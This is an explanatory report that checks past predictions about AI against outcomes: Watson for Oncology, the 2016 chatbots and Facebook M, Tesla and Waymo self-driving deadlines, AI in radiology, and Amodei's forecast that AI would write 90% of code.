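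The scoring rule was also generous. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if Watson listed the doctors' choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". A system that lists several acceptable treatments will do well on this measure.

Even a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that Watson helped. If Watson agrees with the doctors in 93% of cases, it can change the treatment only in the other 7%, and a concordance study does not show whether Watson or the doctors were right in those. Some disagreements had non-medical causes. For example, South Korea's national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

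STAT found no completed study of Watson's effect on patients. Andrew Norden, who had just left his job as a deputy health chief at IBM, compared demanding a clinical trial of Watson to demanding a randomised trial of parachutes. But a parachute's benefit is obvious, and a Florida oncologist told STAT that Watson's advice on a lung cancer patient contained nothing he didn't already know. The case for Watson is much stronger where specialists are scarce. At a Mongolian hospital with no oncologists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time, and patients who would otherwise have seen a generalist may well have had better care.

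IBM's health division had nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit, MM+M reported when IBM was exploring a sale. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

### Scoring Rometty's claims

The claim about the causes of 80% of cancers failed as worded. Watson for Oncology did not discover causes, and STAT concluded that it created no new knowledge. But Rometty probably meant something more modest. Later in 2017, IBM executives told STAT that by the end of the year Watson would offer treatment guidance for 12 cancers that make up 80% of the world's cases, which matches her percentage and deadline. By July 2018 IBM said the number of cancers was 13, so the modest version came true either on time or at most about half a year late. It was also much easier to achieve, because IBM could add a cancer to the list whether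 or not the advice was good.

The billion-user claim is harder to settle. In November 2016 IBM put Watson's reach at 200 million people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wikibon trip report from IBM’s Watson developer conference* (2016), so it needed to grow fivefold in little more than a year. The wording of the claim also varied. Taft refers to "users", Kuo refers to people whom Watson will "touch", and ETCentric's *IBM’s Watson Predicted to Reach 1 Billion People by Q4 2017* refers to people who use it "in some form", with General Motors' in-car service as an example. Only IBM and its partners could count such people, and they could decide whether to include a driver who never spoke to Watson. The claim is best left unresolved, and even a confirmed billion would be little evidence of how useful Watson was to those people.

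### The bots of 2016

A chatbot, or bot, is a program that people use by exchanging messages. On 30 March 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told software developers that conversation could change computing as profoundly as the web or the touchscreen had. He gave no timeframe more specific than "in the years to come". News reports, such as one from the television station KSDK, quoted him as saying "Bots are the new apps". The official transcript, Nadella and Myerson's *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), has the softer "bots are like new applications". Microsoft used the stronger version four months later in *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016).

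Two weeks after Nadella's speech, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook, opened its Messenger app to other companies' bots. He said that he had never met anyone who liked calling a business, and that "no one wants to install an app for each business". SiliconANGLE's *Facebook bids to transform Messenger app into platform for post-app era* (2016) reported that Zuckerberg and his colleagues believed bots would replace apps "over time" as a main way to get products and services online. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it also has no deadline. In the same article, one analyst thought pointing and clicking was still easier than texting, and another thought the AI needed to beat good apps was "still years away".

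Most of these bots were simple. Griffith (2016) describes them as apps programmed to act when certain conditions are met. Typically, a bot showed a menu or looked for a keyword and then followed a script. More ambitious bots used *intent matching*, which Naked Security's *Facebook or Google* (2017) explains with the example of ordering a taxi. The developer lists the things a user might want and gives sample sentences for each. Software trained on those samples assigns every new message to one of the listed intents and picks out details such as the place and time. The script asks for any missing details, and then the bot places the order.

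This works when the user wants something on the list and says it in roughly the expected way, but it breaks easily otherwise. Someone might write "actually, make it two cars, and can the second one wait for my mother?" The message changes an earlier order and adds a request the developer may not have anticipated, so the bot either picks the wrong intent or asks the user to rephrase. Adding more intents helps with common requests, but no list can cover everything people ask for.

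Facebook's bots could meet only about 30% of requests without human help, according to a figure from The Information cited in MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*. It isn't clear whether this covers outside companies' bots, Facebook's own assistant, or both. Digiday's *Drop it like it’s bot* reported that the clothing retailer Everlane, one of the first companies with a Messenger bot, went back to email. In March 2017 Facebook revised the platform to rely less on AI, according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017), and the bots worked better. Facebook also began adding buttons to conversations between friends so that people could book a table or buy a ticket without typing a request to a bot.

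### Facebook M

Facebook launched its assistant M in 2015 for a small group in California, about 2,000 people by Quartz's count. M could buy cinema tickets or order piñatas for a party, but human contractors did most of the work. When the software drafted a reply that made no sense, a contractor wrote a better one, and the software was supposed to learn from the correction, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*.

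Facebook's researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant by itself. According to The Information, the estimate later rose to many millions, which is at least a twentyfold increase. The first estimate was far too optimistic even though it was made for internal use, not publicity. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018, saying it had "learned a lot", as reported in CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018).

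| Who | Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rometty | Watson has more than a billion users | End of 2017 | Unresolved |
| Rometty | Watson works out what causes 80% of cancers | End of 2017 | Missed as worded |
| IBM executives | Watson gives guidance on 12 cancers, 80% of cases | End of 2017 | Met by July 2018, perhaps on time |
| Nadella | Bots are like new applications | "In the years to come" | No deadline to miss |
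| Zuckerberg and colleagues, as reported | Bots replace apps as a main way to get services | "Over time" | No deadline to miss |
| Facebook's researchers | M books restaurants alone after tens of thousands of requests | No date, but a number | Missed |

### Did ChatGPT prove them right?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people adopted chatbots far more widely than they had in 2016. ChatGPT uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes its replies piece by piece instead of choosing from a list of intents, so developers don't have to anticipate each request.

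This supports part of what Nadella said. He predicted that human language would become a new way to operate computers, and for many tasks it has. The change of technique doesn't count against him much, because he never said intent matching would be the method. He spoke of using machine learning to teach computers human language, which describes ChatGPT fairly well.

But Nadella and Zuckerberg were also inviting companies to build bots immediately, with the tools of 2016. Retailers that did so got bots that many customers found worse than a website, and more scripting would not have turned them into ChatGPT. The two may deserve credit for seeing where computing was going, but they deserve little for judging how soon it would get there.

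The claim that bots would replace apps has fared worse. People mostly use a few general-purpose chatbots, often through an app, rather than a separate bot for each shop, airline and bank. Meta, formerly Facebook, is still pursuing the original idea. Huang reports in *Meta Plans New Push for Business Chatbots* that the company is preparing another attempt to get businesses to run AI chatbots on Messenger and WhatsApp, and describes it as a newcomer to the market.

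## Has full self-driving arrived when promised?

Driverless taxis arrived years later than most industry leaders predicted, and they still work only in limited areas. By late 2026, people in 15 American cities could order a driverless car from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. But nobody could buy a car that would drive them anywhere they wanted without supervision, which Elon Musk has been promising Tesla's customers since 2016.

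### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
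| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if it has a problem | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

A system's level of automation depends on who is responsible for the driving, not on how well the car drives. Tesla sells a package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which may complete a whole journey without the owner touching the wheel. It is still a level 2 system because the owner has to watch the road throughout. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that only levels 4 and 5 could count as unsupervised, since a driver at level 3 must still be ready to take over.

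The word "unsupervised" doesn't specify where the car can drive. A level 4 car may work only in part of one city, so a company can announce unsupervised driving once its cars work in a single suburb. Most of Musk's promises sounded much closer to level 5, which means the car can drive anywhere a person could.

It is harder to say whether help from staff outside the car counts as supervision. Waymo's remote team helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The team helps when a car runs into difficulty but doesn't otherwise watch the road for it, so it is reasonable to call these rides unsupervised. A ride is supervised, even with an empty driver's seat, if a company employee in the car is watching the road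 with a stop button within reach.

### Musk's dated claims

| Said | Words | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | "a demonstration drive of full autonomy all the way from LA to New York" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed; Tesla had none |
| January 2025 | "launching unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Launched on time, but with a monitor in the car |
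| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously in the second half of next year" | End of 2026 | Open; almost certain to miss |
| June 2025 | The first Tesla "drives itself from factory end of line all the way to a customer house" | 28 June 2025 | Met |
| July 2025 | "autonomous ride hailing in probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States" | End of 2026 | Open; almost certain to miss |
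| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth next year" | End of 2027 | Open |

In April 2017, Musk still expected the coast-to-coast drive to happen that November or December. In February 2018, after that date had passed, he thought it could happen in three months, or "six months at the outside".

Musk did better at predicting events that were a few weeks or months away and largely under Tesla's control. Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, in the month he had named, but a monitor sat in the front passenger seat, and he had promised an unsupervised service. Days later a Model Y drove about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer's apartment complex with nobody on board. Tesla then switched that car back to the supervised software.

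The July 2025 claim was conditional on regulatory approval, but regulation does not explain why it failed. Texas evidently allowed cars with nobody inside them, since Waymo was running them in Austin by 2024, yet Tesla kept its monitors there through the end of 2025. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still had a safety driver in every car in October 2026. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the data that the state requires for anything above level 2. If that is right, the obstacle in California was at least partly Tesla's own choice.

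Two of the claims in the table are not due until the end of 2026, but neither looks achievable. In January 2026 Musk also expected driverless Teslas in "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. In November they were operating in eight cities, all in Texas or Florida.

On 21 October 2026, Tesla set a new date of the second quarter of 2027 for self-driving in customers' own cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the first step would be for owners to add their cars to the Tesla-managed Robotaxi fleet. Lambert notes that an owner's car would therefore drive itself only where the taxi service already runs. That is much less useful than what Musk described in April 2025, when he was confident that by the end of that year people in many US cities would be able to fall asleep in their car and wake up at their destination.

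Six weeks after Elluswamy's answer, Musk made a much broader claim, telling Tesla's shareholders on 3 December that he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work everywhere in 2027, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (trend, 2026) reports that he would be "shocked" if it didn't, but said its availability would depend on regulators. The claim will be hard to test in countries that forbid driverless cars, but a single place where the system does not work would refute it.

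This time Musk gave a probability of 99%. His Brier score will be 0.98 if the claim fails, close to the worst possible, and 0.0001 if it succeeds. His record on cars, as counted by Greenberg and Travis M., gives little reason to trust that figure.

### Other companies' dates

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also made an optimistic prediction. When California legalised the testing of self-driving cars in September 2012, he said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Google's project, by then renamed Waymo, began giving rides to selected members of the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in April 2017, with an employee behind the wheel. It opened fully driverless rides there to the general public in October 2020. Brin's prediction was correct if supervised rides count; otherwise, the rides came about three years later than he predicted.

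Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car, without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. It never did, and Argo AI, which was developing the car's software, closed in 2022. A month after Ford's announcement, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. Human drivers still provided nearly all of Lyft's rides in 2021, the year it sold its self-driving division to Toyota, and private car ownership was still common in major US cities in 2025.

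General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. Cruise postponed the launch that summer and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) uses the accident to illustrate how quickly one incident can derail a business. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

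These companies used different technology and had different business models, so Musk's temperament can't fully explain the missed dates. But their errors weren't independent, because the companies were competing for the same engineers and investors, and one that announced 2030 while its rivals announced 2021 would have looked as if it was losing. Ford's and Lyft's plans also depended on other people solving the technical problem, which may have made its difficulty easier to underestimate.

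### What exists in late 2026

Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. California had about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September 2026, the most so far, according to Hubbard's analysis of the state regulator's figures. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous peak in April. Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in California that quarter.

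Waymo may also be about to miss a target. In February 2026, when it operated in six metropolitan areas, it said that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo had reached 15 cities in total by the end of October. The target is worded loosely enough that Waymo could count cities where it has only begun testing.

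Waymo's safety record is good. The company compares its crashes over about 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or roughly three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, or roughly 78 instead of 435.

Those are the company's own figures, but outside researchers have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo had the higher rate only in Austin, according to Benzinga's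 *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Neither comparison shows how Waymo's cars would perform on roads they don't use. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. An earlier version of Waymo's own comparison used human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways.

Tesla's service is much smaller. Lambert counted six metropolitan areas in October 2026, and in most of them the service covered only a small part of the city. The cars keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways. They now carry passengers in Texas and Florida without a human monitor on board, while the Bay Area service still uses safety drivers. Some of the cars in Austin are Cybercabs, two-seaters that Tesla builds without a steering wheel or pedals.

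Lambert describes the fleet as small. Counts of Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi miles in October range from nearly 2 million to 3.3 million, around a hundredth of Waymo's total. The higher figure equals a little over three miles for each of the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020.

### Why it took so long

The main technical difficulty is that a car with no driver has to handle a great many unusual situations, each of them rare. Musk described the problem in 2017, when he said that nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. At Waymo's current volume, a fault on one ride in a thousand would mean more than 500 faulty rides a week.

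Much of this difficulty is hard to see while a driver is there to correct the car's occasional mistakes. An owner who intervenes once a month may reasonably feel that the system is almost finished. To remove the driver, engineers have to make such mistakes hundreds or thousands of times rarer, and each remaining type of mistake appears less often in the data the engineers learn from. This probably largely explains why executives who rode in impressive prototypes thought the product was a year or two away.

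Waymo's trouble on freeways is a recent example. After years of testing, it began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It stopped them nationwide in May 2026 because its cars had been entering construction zones, then made corrections and gradually resumed from late July. The cars still entered active construction zones, and one tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Road works are common, and a company with more than 200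 million miles of experience had months to fix the problem.

Even a car that can handle every situation must be shown to be safe, and evidence about fatal crashes builds up slowly because they are rare. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering *m* hundred million miles without a death would be about *e*^(−1.2*m*), which falls below 5% when *m* reaches 2.5. A company would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers, and more if any deaths occurred. Waymo passed that distance only in 2026, and Tesla's robotaxis have covered about 1% of it.

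Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can measure them sooner. This is how the insurers' institute got a clear result from 50 million miles. But miles driven with old software or in a different city are weaker evidence about the cars on the road today.

The choice of sensors may matter too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a car needs other kinds of sensor besides cameras. Waymo uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo has an interest in this argument, and Tesla's driverless rides in Texas and Florida suggest that cameras can be enough on some routes. Tesla has driven too few unsupervised miles to show whether they are enough on harder routes.

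A working system also has to expand one place at a time. Waymo has to map each new area, add cars and, in some states, get permission. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, it started carrying passengers earlier in 2026 but didn't open the service to everyone until 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026), so expansion gets faster with practice.

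Building a robotaxi service is expensive. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Musk largely left this stage out of his forecasts because he expected Tesla to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis with a software update.

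### Three verdicts

Self-driving now works in some places, as it has for Waymo since October 2020 and for Tesla since 2026. The predictions by General Motors and, on the stricter reading, Brin were about three years too early, a fairly modest error for a technology this difficult. Musk's error was larger. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, but Tesla took about ten to run driverless taxis in parts of a few cities.

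No company has a level 5 car, which could drive itself everywhere. The current leader can't use California's freeways, and Tesla's robotaxis mostly stay off highways. Tesla's FSD is approved in nine European Union countries and has more than 100,000 customers there, but Ehsan notes that it still requires a supervising driver. Musk's latest deadline for self-driving that works everywhere is the end of 2027.

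Unsupervised driving also does not work in cars that customers have already bought, apart from demonstrations such as the delivery in June 2025, although some owners paid for the software years ago. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving. Musk conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many older cars whose owners had bought FSD. If Tesla meets its new date of mid-2027, some owners will have cars that can drive themselves inside the Robotaxi zones, as part of a fleet that Tesla runs.

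Tesla could sell a driverless car to a private buyer sooner than that. It hopes to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, for about $30,000 plus about $300 a month for the software. But a Cybercab runs only inside Tesla's approved areas, and it has no steering wheel, so its owner can't drive it anywhere else. Musk told shareholders in December that this was why Tesla was being "a little bit slow" about selling it.

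## Has AI replaced radiologists?

AI has not replaced radiologists. The United States has more radiologists than it did a decade ago, but still too few to meet demand. Software has become much better at reading scans, though, so Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about what software would be able to do should be judged separately from his forecast about the need for radiologists.

*Is the Singularity Near?* quotes Hinton at greater length, including his comparison of a radiologist to a cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but "hasn't yet looked down". He thought deep learning would probably outperform radiologists within five years because it would "get a lot more experience". He wasn't worried that it might take ten, since "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

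He was right that AI could get more experience than a radiologist. *RADAR*, a 2026 paper from Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou, describes a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and the reports doctors had written on them. The hospital's head of radiology says a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes to read a scan. At that rate, reading 400,000 scans would take roughly 70 to 100 years of full-time work.

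### Accuracy on single tasks

Software could beat many radiologists at particular tasks before Hinton's five years were up. In 2019 researchers compared a program that reads mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, with 101 radiologists whose readings came from earlier studies. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, notes that the program outperformed 61% of them, although it couldn't see the women's previous mammograms.

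The same recommendations cite a review of 16 studies with less favorable results for AI. AI beat radiologists when both read a test set of mammograms, but only roughly matched them when researchers compared its readings with the decisions doctors had made in real screening. Doctors may well read less carefully in a test, where no patient depends on the answer.

Some of AI's largest leads over radiologists are on tasks that radiologists don't normally do. Alibaba's Grape model detects stomach cancer on CT scans, and in a 2025 study it found 85.1% of tumours, 21.8 percentage points more than radiologists, according to Particle News' *Alibaba's Grape AI Outperforms Radiologists in Gastric Cancer Detection as Deployment Nears*. Doctors usually diagnose stomach cancer with a camera passed down the throat, so although Grape could save lives, it adds a new use for CT and takes little existing work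 from radiologists.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence from actual screening is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. It randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software first sorted the mammograms by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read those at low or intermediate risk and two read those at high risk, with the software's findings to help them.

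*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. For every 100 women, 90 mammograms were read once and ten were read twice, which makes 110 readings instead of the 200 needed to read them all twice. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial reported, so nearly all of the reduction came from dropping the second reader, not from reading faster.

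*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that an early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Later results were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with no significant rise in false alarms. Non-randomised studies in other countries have had similar results.

| Programme | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Change in reading work |
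|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI, randomised) | 5.0 | 6.4 | −44% |
| Germany (463,094 women) | 5.7 | 6.7 | Not given |
| Denmark (national programme) | 7.0 | 8.2 | −33.5% |

Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some tumours would never have caused harm. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers found in Sweden were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse on this measure, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

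MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI does at least as well as two without it. It does not show that AI is better than radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The reduction in radiologists' work would be hard to repeat in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram already.

### Other hospitals and harder cases

Many systems do worse on scans from hospitals they were not trained on, where the machines, settings and patients differ. HKUST (2026), a university in Hong Kong, says models built for one task need a new version for every new hospital because their accuracy "drops sharply" on unfamiliar images. Retraining them outside the hospital is difficult because privacy rules often stop patients' data from leaving it.

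This problem is getting smaller. RADAR covers 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. Its average AUC was 0.913 in internal tests and about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals, according to *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 新智元. AUC is the chance that the software rates a random scan with the condition as more suspicious than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Stanford model called Merlin also performed well on more than 44,000 outside scans, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*.

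Another test compared RADAR with 26 radiologists from 14 institutions, who each read the scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, including all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The radiologists had only the images, whereas in a hospital they would also know the patient's symptoms, history and blood test results.

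General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were much less accurate at first. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested them on 50 difficult cases in September 2025. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro got up to 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* by CRASH Lab, which made the test.

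The 2026 version has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest model was almost as accurate as the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Most of the gap in scores therefore comes from radiologists being better at knowing when not to answer. CRASH Lab plans to keep adding new models, so the gap may already be smaller.

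*ABRA* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could work as radiology agents that open scans in a viewer, mark findings and file results. When the test supplied the correct findings, seven of the ten models completed at least 90% of the marking tasks, so most could operate the software. When the models had to read the scans themselves, the best completed only 25%.

Hinton's first claim was wrong at five years, unless "better than radiologists" meant better at a few chosen tasks. By November 2021 no system could read the range of scans that a radiologist sees in a week. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, but that doesn't change this assessment, which is also about image analysis. At ten years the claim was nearly right. One model outperforms most radiologists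 across the abdomen, and others match or beat them at breast screening, but the best radiologists still do better on hard cases.

### The number of radiologists

The advice to stop training radiologists has held up much worse. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of US radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute figures cited by AI Forecast Ledger. Part of that growth came before Hinton spoke, but the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

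If American hospitals had taken his advice, the last new radiologists would have qualified around 2021, because a new doctor needs about five years to train in the specialty. Radiologists were leaving the workforce at 2.5% a year by 2022, up from 1.1% in 2014, according to the American College of Radiology's *An Ongoing Partnership*. Five years of departures at that rate, with nobody joining, would have left about 12% fewer radiologists by 2026, in a specialty that was already short of them.

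The institute expects the shortage to last. It projects 47,119 radiologists by 2055 if training places stay at their 2024 level and 52,591 if they increase, compared with 37,482 in 2023, counted slightly differently, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*. Demand for scans should grow by about as much. Some radiologists doubt that anyone can forecast this 30 years ahead, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. Their doubt is reasonable, because the projection is based mainly on population growth, ageing and departures, and AI could make it wrong. AI Forecast Ledger now features the projection prominently in its verdict on Hinton, but the past headcount is much better evidence.

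Training programmes are still expanding. According to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), they offered 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than the year before, although fewer people applied. One year's fall in applicants could have many causes. Radiology remains among the best-paid medical specialties in the United States. Hospitals that can't fill posts rely on temporary staff, and 29% of radiologists have done temporary work, according to a report summarised by Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

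### Why better software didn't remove the jobs

Most tools that hospitals bought detect only one kind of problem, such as a bleed in the brain or a nodule in the lung. A radiologist who uses one still has to check the rest of the scan, as well as the tool's findings. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that such tools can slow radiologists down by making them work out which alerts are false (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). RADAR is unusual in covering a whole region of the body. In its reader test, doctors who used it were 30.7% faster and about 10% better at spotting disease.

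Reading scans is also only part of the work. Radiologists advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and carry out procedures, such as blocking a bleeding vessel while watching it on a screen. This procedural work, called interventional radiology, is growing. AuntMinnie (2026) reports that programmes offered 70 first-year places in it in 2026, up from 52.

The law and the payment system also favour keeping a human reader. In the United States, the doctor who signs a report is responsible for it. If software issued the report alone, the hospital or the manufacturer would have to accept that liability, and a single missed cancer can be very expensive. Medicare and private insurers generally pay a fee for a doctor's interpretation, so a hospital that removed the doctor would save a salary but could lose the fee.

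Someone also has to be able to tell when the software is wrong. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues that a doctor can't safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to catch the machine's mistakes. Xiao Wenbo, the head of radiology at the hospital that helped build RADAR, has seen junior doctors write nearly senior-level reports with RADAR's help and fall back to junior level without it. Xiao wants them to read each scan themselves before they look at the AI's answer. This is safer, but it gives up much of the time the AI could save.

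Extra scans may use up the time that AI saves. Suppose that reading scans takes half of a radiologist's working time and AI cuts reading time by 30.7%. Total work per scan then falls by about 15%, so the same staff can handle 18% more scans. The Neiman Institute expects imaging to grow by between 17% and 25% by 2055, depending on the type of scan, so that growth alone would roughly cancel the saving. Faster and cheaper reading may also lead doctors to order more scans.

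### Delayed or refuted?

The same calculation shows how replacement could still happen. If AI cut reading time by 80%, the same staff could handle 67% more scans, far more than the projected growth. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless lower reading costs led to many more scans. AI could save that much time only if it read a large share of scans with no doctor checking them, which no major screening programme could do until recently.

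That has begun to change in Europe. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the German company Vara obtained certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast screens in 32 European countries without a radiologist reviewing them. The great majority of screens are normal, so this could remove far more reading than MASAI did, but screening programmes still have to adopt the software.

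American regulators have not gone as far. In June, the Food and Drug Administration gave "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). A similar product from Harrison.ai received it in November, according to the company (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). That status speeds up a product's review but does not approve it for sale, and a doctor would still have to check the drafts. Some new "AI-native" radiology practices already claim to make their doctors more efficient (Here & Now, *How AI is reshaping radiology*, 2026).

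The most direct test of replacement is under way in Britain. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 screening sites that will examine whether AI can replace the second person who reads each mammogram. If it succeeds, the screening service could do the same work with about half as many readings by radiologists. Because radiologists are in short supply, the service would probably move them to other scans before cutting any posts.

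## Does AI write 90% of code?

AI was not writing 90% of code in September 2025, when Dario Amodei's deadline passed. It has since come close to that share at his company, Anthropic. Across the software industry, AI was writing roughly half of new code by mid-2026, judging by developers' own estimates.

### What Amodei predicted

Amodei made the prediction on 10 March 2025, when answering a question about jobs. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. He was more cautious in predicting that in a year "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code.

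Only the first half of this is a confident prediction. On Kent's scale, "I think" would mean roughly 75%, but "may" has no number. The second half therefore can't be given a Brier score, and if it turned out wrong, that would count only slightly against Amodei.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He began with "what we are finding", which suggests that he was drawing on Anthropic's experience, but he spoke of "the code" and "a world", which most listeners would have taken to mean code in general. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how its parts fit together and whether the design is secure, so he was not predicting that 90% of programmers would soon lose their jobs.

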